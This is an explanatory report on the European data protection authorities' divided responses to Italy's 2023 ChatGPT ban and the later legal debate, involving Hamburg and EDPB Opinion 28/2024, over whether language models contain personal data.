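# How European data protection authorities divided over Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban

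## Italy's order of March 2023 and the law that allowed it

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered the American company OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT, the chatbot it had released four months earlier. The order was temporary, and ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of April. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. An independent public authority enforces the GDPR in each member state, and the German states also have their own authorities. Any of these national authorities could have given OpenAI the same order in the spring of 2023, but no other authority in the EU did.

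European data protection authorities then disagreed about whether a ban was sensible and who gets to decide cases involving a company that serves the whole EU. Later, they also disagreed about what the law protects inside a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word.

### The leak of 20 March 2023

The episode began on Monday 20 March, when a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. In *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, OpenAI traced this to a server change that caused a burst of cancelled requests. The servers shared a pool of connections to a store of user information. If a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, its reply could stay in the connection and go to whoever used that connection next. Usually the result was an error message, but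 sometimes it was another person's data.

For nine hours, the same bug may have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of active subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. OpenAI took the service down, fixed the bug and apologised.

OpenAI said the leak had potentially affected 440 people in Italy. That figure appears in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. A court in Rome annulled the decision in 2026 on grounds of competence. The Garante had learned of the leak from the press. OpenAI had reported it on 23 March only to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), and said afterwards that it had assumed the DPC would tell the other authorities.

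### Four terms from the GDPR

The order that followed had little to do with the leak, and it's hard to understand without four terms from the GDPR as it stood in 2023.

*Personal data* are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A ChatGPT subscriber's email address is personal data, and so is a sentence about a named dentist on a public web page. *Processing* covers almost anything one can do with data, including collecting and storing them, so OpenAI processes personal data when it copies that page into its training text.

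The *controller* is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and is responsible for that processing. The Garante treated OpenAI as the controller for ChatGPT. OpenAI, rather than the user who types a question, chooses what text the model learns from.

A *legal basis* is the justification a controller needs before it processes personal data. The GDPR has six: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public interest and legitimate interest. OpenAI relied on contract to process what account holders type, since it can't answer them without doing so. Contract doesn't cover the dentist's data, because the dentist may never have opened an account.

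*Legitimate interest* allows a controller to use personal data without consent if the interest is real, the use is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the interest. OpenAI relied on this basis for training, arguing that both it and society had an interest in building safe and useful AI. To show that the use was necessary, it told the Garante that it could not exclude personal information from training in advance, because the model needs such information to learn how language works. To show that people's rights did not outweigh the interest, it pointed to safeguards such as leaving out websites that hold large volumes of personal data. People have a right to object to the use of their data on this basis.

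### Order no. 112: what the Garante banned

The Garante's president issued order no. 112 on his own, under a rule for urgent cases, and the full panel ratified it on 8 April. In an English translation, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023) contains four findings:

- OpenAI gave no information to users, or to other people whose data it had collected.
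- It had no appropriate legal basis for collecting personal data and training on them.
- ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data about people.
- It did not check anyone's age, although its own terms reserved the service for people of 13 and over.

*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the GDPR articles that the Garante considered breached: 5 (general principles), 6 (legal basis), 8 (children's consent), 13 (information) and 25 (data protection by design).

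The order's four findings concern how ChatGPT worked on an ordinary day. They do not include the leak, though the Garante mentioned it in the press release that Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* appears to reproduce. This matters for the later dispute because OpenAI had repaired the leak on the day it found it, whereas the four findings, if correct, would hold in every other EU country too.

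The order is very short, giving each finding about a sentence, and does not discuss legitimate interest. OpenAI later produced an undated assessment of its legitimate interest, said it had finished a first draft on 24 February 2023, and noted that its privacy policy of 14 March had mentioned legitimate interests in developing its services. In its 2024 decision, the Garante answered that both came months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 and that the policy's wording was too vague for people to understand. The Garante also narrowed its complaint about missing information. It acknowledged that a privacy policy for users existed, in English, but found that it contained nothing about non-users and nothing clear about training. The order's "no information" was therefore an overstatement, but the narrower complaint looks solid, since the policy described purposes to users in phrases like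 "to conduct research".

The order imposed a provisional limitation, with immediate effect, on OpenAI's processing of the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. Because the limitation covered all of that data, it amounted to a ban on processing. The order applied only to OpenAI, and it didn't forbid anyone in Italy to use a chatbot.

OpenAI itself decided to close its website to Italians, which the Garante had not told it to do. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT there, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). It's hard to see what else would have worked at short notice, since ChatGPT can't answer a person in Italy without processing what that person types. But the block addressed only part of the order. The Garante was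 also concerned with people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data were in the training text, and the models trained on that text kept running for users everywhere else.

### Order no. 114 and the return of the service

OpenAI cooperated from the start. It offered a meeting on 3 April, its managers spoke to the Garante's panel by video on 5 April, and it sent letters on 6 and 7 April that included a request to lift the ban. It had sixty days to challenge the order in court but did not. The dispute's history in the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) includes no lawsuit before the one against the 2024 fine.

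On 11 April the Garante replied with order no. 114 (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). It set nine conditions and suspended the ban from the moment OpenAI met the first seven. The right-hand column below is based on OpenAI's own reports to the Garante.

| The Garante's condition | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tell users and non-users how it trains on their data and what their rights are | 30 April | Published a privacy policy on training |
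| 2. Give people in Italy, users or not, a tool to object to training on data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Put up a form for objections and erasure, open to Europeans generally |
| 3. Give them a tool to correct inaccurate data or, where correction is technically impossible, to erase them | 30 April | Took requests by email or through the same form; said it was still researching correction |
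| 4. Show users the privacy notice before they register | 30 April | Linked it on the home, log-in and sign-up pages |
| 5. Stop citing contract as the basis for training on users' data; choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6. If it chose legitimate interest, let users object to training on their data | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| 7. Add an age gate that keeps out minors by the age they declare | 30 April | Refused under-13s; admitted 13- to 17-year-olds who confirmed a parent's consent |
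| 8. Submit a plan for age verification, to start by 30 September | 31 May | Proposed several methods, then hired an outside firm, Yoti |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement |

The fifth condition probably mattered most later. On 30 March the Garante had found no appropriate legal basis for training. Twelve days later it told OpenAI to choose one from a list that included legitimate interest. The condition concerned only users' data, but the second and third conditions rested on the assumption that training on other people's data would continue as long as those people could object. The authority kept the right to examine OpenAI's choice afterwards, according to its press release on the order (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, *ChatGPT*, 2023). It never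 ruled on whether legitimate interest was a suitable basis, and in the 2024 decision it left that question to the DPC.

OpenAI's answer to the third condition was the weakest of its answers to the seven it had to meet first. Correcting a fact inside a trained model was, and remains, much harder than correcting a line in a database. OpenAI later told the Garante that it tried to fix errors by further training, and that where this failed it kept all of the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

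ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after OpenAI had "addressed or clarified" the Garante's concerns, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). The Garante welcomed the changes and said its investigation would continue. Privacy Laws & Business, in *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, noted that OpenAI had applied many of the changes across Europe, so the Italian order also affected users in countries whose authorities had issued no order. Despite the word "withdraws" in that title, Order no. 114 only suspended the ban, and the Garante reserved the right to step in again if OpenAI's measures proved inadequate.

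The last condition caused some friction between OpenAI and the Garante. On 15 May OpenAI told the Garante that it had placed an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in *La Repubblica* and bought space in two newspapers. Three days later the Garante expressed "strong opposition" because OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. The campaign led to one of the charges behind the 2024 fine.

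### The powers in Article 58

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every data protection authority the same powers. Some are investigative, such as the power to demand information from a company, audit it and enter its premises. Others are corrective. An authority can warn a company that planned processing is likely to break the law, or reprimand it for processing that already has. It can order the company to honour a person's request, to correct or erase data, or to bring its processing into line with the GDPR in a set way by a set date. It can impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". It can also impose fines, which for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

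The Garante used four of these powers on OpenAI, starting with the ban on 30 March. The first formal request for information listed in its 2024 decision came five days later, on 4 April, with questions about how ChatGPT worked and what OpenAI told people. The Garante issued the order to comply on 11 April and the fine in November 2024.

Article 58 does not oblige an authority to start with the mildest measure, but the preamble to the GDPR requires each measure to be necessary and proportionate, and calls for a hearing before an authority takes a measure against someone. The Garante justified going straight to a ban on grounds of urgency, above all the risk to children who could use ChatGPT without any age check. An authority that shared all four of the Garante's concerns could still reasonably have thought that it should send written questions first.

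### Why Italy could act alone

Under Article 3, the GDPR can apply to a company with no office in the EU if the company offers goods or services to people there. OpenAI accepted that the GDPR had come to apply to ChatGPT but disputed the date. It argued that it had released a research preview, and that the law became relevant only once people in the EU had discovered it and begun to use it as a service. The Garante replied that the test is whether the company intended to offer a service, and that putting a free, easy-to-use chatbot online for the whole world on 30 November 2022 was enough to show that intention.

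Article 55 sets the general rule that each authority is competent on the territory of its own country. No other rule applies to a company without an EU establishment, so such a company has to deal with every authority separately. The ban therefore applied only in Italy, and the Garante held that OpenAI should have reported the March leak to it directly, and to every other authority whose residents were affected.

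Article 56 changes this for companies that have an establishment in the EU. If such a company's processing affects people in several countries, it answers mainly to the lead authority, which is the authority of the country where it has its main or only establishment. This arrangement is called the one-stop-shop. The lead authority has to send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board (the Board), where all the national authorities sit, settles the matter. But the other authorities normally can't run their own cases in parallel.

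OpenAI was close to this position when Italy imposed the ban. It says it founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before order no. 112. But registering a company isn't enough by itself. The Garante cited a 2019 opinion of the Board that requires an establishment to be a real and lasting operation. The DPC formally recognised the Irish subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment only on 15 February 2024, and until then each national authority had to decide for itself how to deal with ChatGPT.

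## How the other authorities responded, April 2023 to May 2024

In the days after the ban, the data protection authorities of France, Germany and Ireland contacted the Garante to learn the reasons for its order. A spokesperson for the DPC promised to coordinate with the rest of the EU, according to iTnews Asia's *Germany could block ChatGPT if needed, says data protection chief*. By early June several authorities outside Italy had opened investigations or sent OpenAI questionnaires, but none of them had ordered it to stop processing anyone's data.

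### Dixon's warning and the Bard delay

Helen Dixon, who led the DPC, made the best-known argument against a ban on 20 April 2023, at a Bloomberg conference in County Wicklow. She said that generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) needed regulation, but that authorities had to work out how to regulate it properly before "rushing into prohibitions that really aren't going to stand up". According to Reuters (2023), she said the DPC was still trying to understand large language models and where their training data came from. She also said that the debate extended to thousands of ChatGPT equivalents and raised copyright and defamation problems that go far beyond data protection.

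Dixon did not claim that ChatGPT complied with the GDPR or explain why a ban would fail. But on the same panel she answered critics who found the DPC too slow with large technology companies. The Irish Times' *Data protection boss Dixon rejects criticism over enforcement* quotes her on the complexity of finding the facts, the need for fair procedures and the 200-page decisions that result. By that standard, the very short order no. 112 would have been hard to defend in court if OpenAI had challenged it.

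Dixon did not oppose bans in principle. At the same event, she said the DPC would rule by 12 May on Facebook's transfers of European data to the United States, and that ruling could have stopped the transfers. It followed a long investigation in which the DPC was the lead authority for Facebook's owner, Meta. The DPC didn't have that role for OpenAI, whose new Irish subsidiary did not yet count as an establishment. This doesn't fully explain the DPC's restraint, because it could still have issued an order covering people in Ireland, as the Garante had for people in Italy.

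That summer the DPC itself delayed the launch of a chatbot, Google's Bard, because Google had not supplied a data protection impact assessment or other documents showing that it could handle people's data lawfully (Air and Hunt, 2023, *ChatGPT: European regulators take chatbots to task*). A data protection impact assessment describes a company's planned processing, its risks to people and the measures against those risks. The GDPR requires one before high-risk processing starts.

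The delay kept Bard from users in the EU, much as the Garante's action had kept ChatGPT from users in Italy, but the DPC was in a much easier position. It was Google's lead authority because the company had its European headquarters in Dublin. Bard had no EU users to cut off yet, and the DPC could object to missing paperwork without first deciding whether training a language model on web pages was legal.

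### Germany's federal and state authorities

At first, Germany seemed the country most likely to follow Italy. On Monday 3 April the newspaper *Handelsblatt* quoted the office of Ulrich Kelber, the federal data protection commissioner, as saying that a similar step was possible in Germany "in principle". iTnews Asia and Yeni Şafak's *Germany may consider blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (2023) attribute the words to Kelber, while a news story archived by News Sniffer attributes them to a spokeswoman. The statement was weaker than the headlines, since it described only a legal possibility and Kelber outlined no plan to act on it.

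He also couldn't have used it, Kelber's office told *Handelsblatt*, because the German states' authorities supervise most private companies. The federal government gave a similar answer in June, when AfD members of parliament asked whether it could block ChatGPT or planned to. In the Bundestag's *ChatGPT und Datenschutz* (2023), the government replied that the GDPR applied to OpenAI and that any measures were up to the independent data protection authorities.

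Among the German state commissioners, Dieter Kugelmann of Rhineland-Palatinate talked most openly about a ban. He said the German authorities were considering one, according to a press summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He also said that using personal data to train an AI required a legal basis. In Air and Hunt's account, he would consider a ban if OpenAI had no such basis.

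Hesse's commissioner said on 13 April that he shared the Garante's concerns, but that "hasty assessments" would not do justice to the importance of the issues. On 19 April he said he had sent OpenAI questions. Clyde & Co's *ChatGPT faces further investigation from the EU and Beyond* (2023) describes this as part of a joint effort with Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Schleswig-Holstein. Kugelmann's state, Rhineland-Palatinate, was therefore also sending questions, despite the talk of a ban.

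Baden-Württemberg's commissioner argued on 24 April that the questions had to come first because nobody could fully judge whether OpenAI complied with the law without knowing the purposes of the processing and the data that fed the model. He also worried that users' prompts could reveal a person's politics, religion or sexual life. Schleswig-Holstein's authority asked whether OpenAI had carried out an impact assessment and dealt with the risks it identified.

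Hesse sent a further questionnaire on 1 June, with answers due by the end of the month. It covered subjects close to those in the Garante's findings: legal basis, transparency, training and children. Hesse asked about children under 16. The GDPR requires a parent's consent below that age when an online service relies on consent, unless a country sets a lower age.

### Investigations in Spain and France

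In early April 2023, Spain's authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), asked the European Data Protection Board to take up ChatGPT because it thought a service with such an effect on people's rights needed coordinated action, according to Catalan News' *Spain's data protection agency investigating ChatGPT creators OpenAI* (2023). IAPP's *AEPD urges EDPB probe into ChatGPT* reported that a spokesperson spoke of "harmonised actions" under the GDPR.

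The AEPD then opened an investigation on its own initiative on 13 April, the day the Board discussed the matter. Telecinco's *España inicia una investigación a OpenAI, propietaria de ChatGPT* (2023) describes this as *actuaciones previas de investigación*, preliminary inquiries to gather facts before the authority decides whether to start proceedings that can lead to a fine. The AEPD's announcement referred only to a "possible" breach and said the authority supported innovative technologies that fully respected the law.

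The French authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), acted in response to complaints. It had received two by 5 April, according to The Jakarta Post's *ChatGPT faces growing scrutiny in Europe* (2023). Zoé Vilain of the campaign group Janus International complained that she had not been asked to accept terms of use or a privacy policy when she tried to open an account. David Libeau, a developer, had found personal information about himself. By 13 April the CNIL had received five complaints, including one from the member of parliament Éric Bothorel, and had announced a procedure to examine them, according to Blocman's *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (2023). Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, said that blocking ChatGPT was not the answer.

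The CNIL investigated OpenAI while still working out what the rules required. Its action plan of 16 May, *Artificial intelligence* (2023), confirmed the procedure against OpenAI and said that the legal framework for training and using generative AI needed clarifying. The CNIL promised guidance on how to apply the GDPR's requirement of a defined purpose to a general-purpose model, how to select training data, and how people could see their data, correct it or object to its use.

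Slides by a CNIL official show that this work was still at an early stage in June 2023 (Vallet, 2023). One question was whether website owners could keep their pages out of training data with a file like robots.txt, which they already use to ask search engines not to crawl pages. Vallet thought the comparison with search engines was only partly valid, because a language model has many more uses than a search index, and marked the question as still under consideration.

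The Dutch authority followed on 7 June 2023, asking OpenAI how it handled personal data, including whether it trained its models on what people typed into ChatGPT.

### Law, evidence and competence

In these statements, no authority argued that the Garante had misread the GDPR. Hesse openly shared its concerns. Kugelmann would have considered a ban if there was no legal basis, which was one of the Garante's findings. The CNIL came closest to disagreeing on the law. It thought the rules on training needed clarifying, while the Garante had at first been sure enough to find a breach, but the Garante's second order had already softened that position.

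The larger disagreement was over how much evidence an authority needed before acting. The Garante had acted on what it could see from outside, while the DPC and the German states first wanted to know what was in the training data. The case for waiting was much stronger for the finding on the legal basis for training than for the one on age checks. Anyone could check whether ChatGPT asked for a user's age by opening an account, so a questionnaire would have added little. Whether legitimate interest covered training was harder to judge, because the answer depended on why OpenAI needed the data and what safeguards it had, and only OpenAI could supply most of that information.

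Lack of legal competence prevented Kelber from imposing a ban, but it did not prevent the state authorities, the DPC, the AEPD or the CNIL from doing so. The AEPD preferred joint action because OpenAI could face different demands in each country over the same product if every authority acted alone.

### The taskforce

On 13 April the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) met by video, and the Garante reported on what it had done. The members decided to launch a taskforce to exchange information and encourage cooperation on possible enforcement against OpenAI, according to the minutes in the EDPB's *78th Plenary meeting* (2023). The Board's secretariat was to gather participants from the authorities that wanted to join. The members kept the discussion confidential, and the minutes don't record whether anyone criticised the Italian ban.

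The taskforce could not decide cases, order OpenAI to do anything, fine the company or overrule a national authority. The Board did have such power in another case at the same meeting, where it adopted a binding decision on Facebook's data transfers by 27 votes from EU members, with one abstention. Other authorities had objected to the DPC's draft, so the Board settled whether the final decision had to include a fine or an order to comply. The ChatGPT case had no lead authority and no draft decision, so the Board had no such dispute to settle.

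The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) states that the Board made the taskforce's mandate more specific in January 2024. The taskforce was to exchange information about contacts with OpenAI and current enforcement, help the authorities coordinate their public statements, and quickly list the issues that needed a common approach. The authorities also drew up a common questionnaire for OpenAI, which they attached to the report.

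### The report of May 2024

The Board published the report on 24 May 2024, more than a year after setting up the taskforce. The investigations behind it covered the period before February 2024, when OpenAI gained a lead authority in Ireland. The authorities called their conclusions preliminary and described them as the "common denominator" of their readings of the GDPR (Varley, 2024, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*). It's therefore best to read the report as the minimum they could all accept.

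The taskforce split OpenAI's processing into five stages:

1. collecting training data, including by web scraping (the automated copying of web pages)
2. preparing the data, for example by filtering them
3. training the model
4. taking in users' prompts and producing answers
5. training the model further on those prompts

The split is useful because the stages affect different people. The first three can involve people who have never used ChatGPT, while the last two begin with a user who has chosen to type something.

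**Web scraping and legitimate interest.** The taskforce did not reject legitimate interest as OpenAI's basis for scraping, but it stressed that people's reasonable expectations count when their interests are weighed against OpenAI's. Safeguards could tip the balance in OpenAI's favour, but OpenAI would have to prove that they worked. According to William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT And The EDPB* (2024), the taskforce suggested that a company could set precise collection criteria, leave out certain kinds of data, avoid sources such as public social media profiles, and delete or anonymise personal data before training.

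Barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, in *The Data Brief*, read this as opening a route to lawful scraping, which seems right. But the authorities left national investigations to decide whether OpenAI had followed it. The suggested safeguards would also be demanding if an authority insisted on them. Full anonymisation before training would come close to requiring what OpenAI had told the Garante it could not do.

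The GDPR forbids processing sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or politics, unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest isn't one. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". According to the law firm Philip Lee, the taskforce said it was not enough for a page to be publicly accessible; the person must have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make the data public. The taskforce also accepted that a company could hardly check this case by case across a huge collection of web pages. Taken strictly, those two points would make it very difficult to scrape the open web lawfully. The taskforce suggested filtering to reduce the problem, but it didn't say how much sensitive data could remain before the processing became unlawful.

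On fairness, the authorities agreed that OpenAI could not pass its responsibilities on to users, even with a clause in the terms and conditions that makes them responsible for what they type. Some people will enter personal data, including other people's, into a chatbot that is open to the public, and The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT* notes that the provider remains responsible for complying with the GDPR when they do.

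**Transparency.** The taskforce accepted that a company usually can't practicably inform every person whose data it scrapes, Verdict reported. The GDPR has an exemption for such cases if the company meets its conditions. Users are easier to reach, so OpenAI has to tell them clearly that it may train on what they type. This is consistent with the Garante's order no. 114, which had not required OpenAI to write to each person.

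Accuracy was the issue on which the authorities came closest to criticising OpenAI directly. ChatGPT's answers can be false, and users tend to take them as fact. The taskforce wanted OpenAI to warn users explicitly that an answer may be biased or made up. It also wrote that such measures, though helpful, were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". On the day of publication, Reuters ran the headline *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*.

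The headline slightly overstates the report. The authorities had agreed that a warning alone doesn't satisfy the GDPR, which supports the Garante's finding the year before on inaccurate data. They had not settled what would satisfy it, or how often an answer about a person may be wrong. PYMNTS's *European Data Protection Authorities to Investigate OpenAI’s ChatGPT* quotes the Board's caution that the report did not prejudge any national authority's findings.

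People have the right to see, correct and erase their data, and the taskforce wanted OpenAI to make this easy. Complaints in Austria and Poland concerned these rights. According to CPO Magazine, the privacy group noyb complained in Austria in April 2024 that ChatGPT kept giving wrong birth dates for noyb's founder, Max Schrems, and never indicated that it lacked the correct one.

When OpenAI could not correct an error for technical reasons, it suggested that people ask for erasure instead, as the Garante had allowed in 2023. The taskforce noted this practice without clearly approving or forbidding it, according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", which is hard to reconcile with the Garante's concession. For someone like Schrems, correction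 would make ChatGPT give the right birth date, while erasure would at best stop it from giving any.

It was also unclear what erasure meant for a trained model. Vallet's slides had mentioned filters that change what a chatbot produces without altering the model. The taskforce did not decide whether a model with such filters still contained personal data that OpenAI had to erase.

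## Whether a language model contains personal data: Hamburg and the Board, 2024 to 2026

The taskforce's report left open whether a language model contains personal data. Less than two months later, on 15 July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded in a paper that it does not. If so, nobody can ask OpenAI to erase their data from the model. The Board reached a different conclusion that December. Hamburg has since adopted the Board's approach, but it still supervises AI largely as its own paper suggested.

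### Hamburg's argument

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, the HmbBfDI's discussion paper, starts by distinguishing a model from the system around it. ChatGPT is a system that includes a user interface, input and output filters, and sometimes a web search that adds information to the user's question. The model is the component that turns text into a likely continuation, and Hamburg's claim concerned only the model.

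Before training, software splits text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and gives each token a number. Hamburg's example was the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied), in which the name becomes four tokens, "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's parameters, billions of numbers that determine how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. After "Mü", for instance, "ller" may be more likely than "he", which would form *Mühe* (effort). The HmbBfDI concluded that the model doesn't store the name Mia Müller anywhere, and that it generates a new sentence about her rather than looking one up.

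Hamburg's legal argument depends on the word "relating" in the GDPR's definition of personal data. The EU Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data. As Hamburg read these cases, each item refers to a particular person or to something about that person. A token like "ller" does neither, and its link to "Mü" reflects a pattern in the German language. On this reading, it doesn't matter how easily someone could identify Mia Müller, because the stored information doesn't relate to her.

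Researchers had already made models reproduce training text, so Hamburg also had a fallback argument. The Court held in 2016 that a way of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI thought that extracting training text could fail both tests. Extraction takes expertise and time, and checking whether an output is genuine or made up usually requires a copy of the training data. Deliberately getting around a developer's protections might also be illegal in Germany.

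Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in October 2023, in guidelines on AI for public bodies. It compared a model to a statistical report, which isn't personal data if it contains only aggregated results.

Hamburg summed up its position in three theses:

1. Storing a language model is not processing of personal data.
2. People's rights to see, correct and erase their data can't apply to the model itself, though they can apply to a system's inputs and outputs.
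3. Training on personal data must comply with the GDPR, but unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful to use the finished model.

Hamburg still applied the GDPR to training, prompts and outputs. OpenAI would need a legal basis for training, and people could demand a correction if ChatGPT gave false information about them. But OpenAI could meet that demand with a filter, without changing the model. The third thesis probably mattered most to businesses, since it let them run another company's model without worrying about how that company had obtained its training data.

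*Take-Aways (AI)*, a Swiss legal commentary on datenrecht.ch, described Hamburg's theses as well-founded overall but said the opposite could also be argued. It suggested that Hamburg might have feared a de facto ban on language models, and that exceptions in the law would be a better way to avoid one.

### A correct birth date

Suppose a chatbot correctly answers when a certain person was born. Hamburg would treat the answer as personal data but would say the model contains none. The date could have come from a web search or something the user typed earlier. It could also be a lucky guess, but even with the year given, a random guess would be right only about once in 365 tries. If the chatbot gets many people's dates right with its search switched off, the parameters must hold that information in some form.

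I think this is a serious problem for the Mia Müller example.

 

When a certain date follows a certain person's name, that is a fact about the person, unlike the tendency of "ller" to follow "Mü", which is a fact about German. The tokens in the date mean nothing separately, but together they can relate to someone, just as letters can when they form a sentence. Hamburg's argument about effort doesn't help much here, because the user has asked an ordinary question and can check the answer against a public source without seeing the training data.

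Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, made a similar objection in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025). She wrote that chatbot users can extract training data with simple questions beginning "Who is…". She thought anyone could very probably identify at least some people from a publicly available general-purpose model, if only because researchers keep trying and succeeding. But she accepted that a model could count as anonymous if identification was unlikely in practice, even if users could extract some data.

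The wrong birth dates that ChatGPT gave for Max Schrems fit Hamburg's description of a language model better than they fit a database, which would have returned the right date or nothing. But the errors don't show that the model contained no information about him, and a false statement about an identified person is still personal data.

### The evidence on memorisation

A model memorises training data when it retains parts of it in a form that it can reproduce. The best-known evidence of this in 2024 was *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text from the ChatGPT of the time, some of them with personal details. The HmbBfDI replied that the $200 left out the researchers' expertise, their time and the comparison with nine terabytes of text.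 That is a fair point about the resources needed to prove memorisation on a large scale, but someone looking for one person's details doesn't need to do that.

Later studies found much longer memorised passages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely models were to reproduce passages from published books word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing any given short excerpt from about 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The largest models had not memorised most of the books tested.

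Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. They recovered about 77% of the same book almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3, without bypassing any safeguards. When they bypassed safeguards, they recovered 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4% from GPT-4.1.

These results make it hard to argue that models keep only general patterns of language. But the text of Harry Potter appears on the web many times, while a dentist's personal data may appear only once, so the results may not apply to such data. Bortnikov and Gosten, two officials of Germany's federal data protection authority, note in their slides *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (2026) that much of the research available in mid-2025 dealt with memorisation in general rather than with personal data.

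Borkar, Jagielski, Lee and colleagues did study personal details in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), training models with some people's details added or removed. Adding details made the models memorise other people's details up to about 7.5 times as much, and removing some could lead a model to memorise others. Pesch warned of a similar problem with erasing data from a finished model, and therefore thought a filter might be adequate in some cases.

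### Opinion 28/2024

On 4 September 2024, after its dealings with Meta over AI training, the DPC asked the Board for an opinion. It told the Board that the national authorities had no common position. The Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* followed on 17 December. It addresses AI models generally and doesn't decide any company's case, but national authorities are supposed to take the utmost account of it.

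**When a model is anonymous.** The Board rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. Authorities have to decide case by case, and a model passes only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into training:

- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain them, intentionally or not, by querying it

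Both depend on the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An authority should consider the training data, who has access to the model, the cost and time involved, and the available technology. A model that only employees can use may therefore count as anonymous more easily than one open to the public. A model built to give out personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't count as anonymous.

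Hamburg had also relied on the test of reasonable means, but only as a fallback. The EDPB made it the main test because information can relate to a person even when it takes the form of parameters. The EDPB also considered accidental disclosure, whereas Hamburg had concentrated on deliberate attacks. Under the EDPB's test, a model would be very hard to classify as anonymous if a public chatbot using it readily gave people's correct birth dates from its training data.

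The company has to prove that its model is anonymous. It can show how it chose and filtered its sources, whether it used privacy-preserving training methods, and how well the model resisted known attacks. Output filters can reduce what users obtain through queries, but they may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model. A filter alone therefore doesn't make a model anonymous, which partly answers the question the taskforce had left open.

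It also undercuts Hamburg's second thesis. If a model isn't anonymous, it contains personal data, and there is no longer a reason in principle to limit people's rights to the output. The Board pointed out that people can request deletion of unlawfully processed data, subject to the GDPR's conditions. It didn't explain how a company should delete one person's data from billions of parameters.

The EDPB kept the three conditions for relying on legitimate interest as a legal basis and explained how they apply to AI models. A company has to state its interest precisely, and developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify. The processing isn't necessary if the company could reach its aim in a less intrusive way, for example with less personal data.

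When authorities weigh people's rights against the company's interest, they can ask whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data, given where they posted it and whether they know it is online. A company can strengthen its case by filtering its sources (as the taskforce had suggested), replacing names with invented ones, or offering an unconditional opt-out before training. Measures that the GDPR already requires don't count as extra safeguards.

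This did not directly conflict with Hamburg's paper, which had required a legal basis for training without settling which one. In its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025), the HmbBfDI drew attention to the condition of necessity. A developer could fail to meet that condition if it trained on more personal data than it needed, a real possibility given how much text these models use.

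**Unlawful training.** The Board considered three scenarios:

| Scenario | The Board's answer |
|---|---|
| The developer trains a model unlawfully, the model retains personal data, and the developer uses it | Unlawful training may make the later use unlawful too, depending on the case |
| The same, but another company uses the model | Authorities should ask whether that company made an appropriate check of how the developer trained it |
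| The developer trains unlawfully but then makes the model anonymous | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model if no personal data are involved, so the earlier breach shouldn't affect it |

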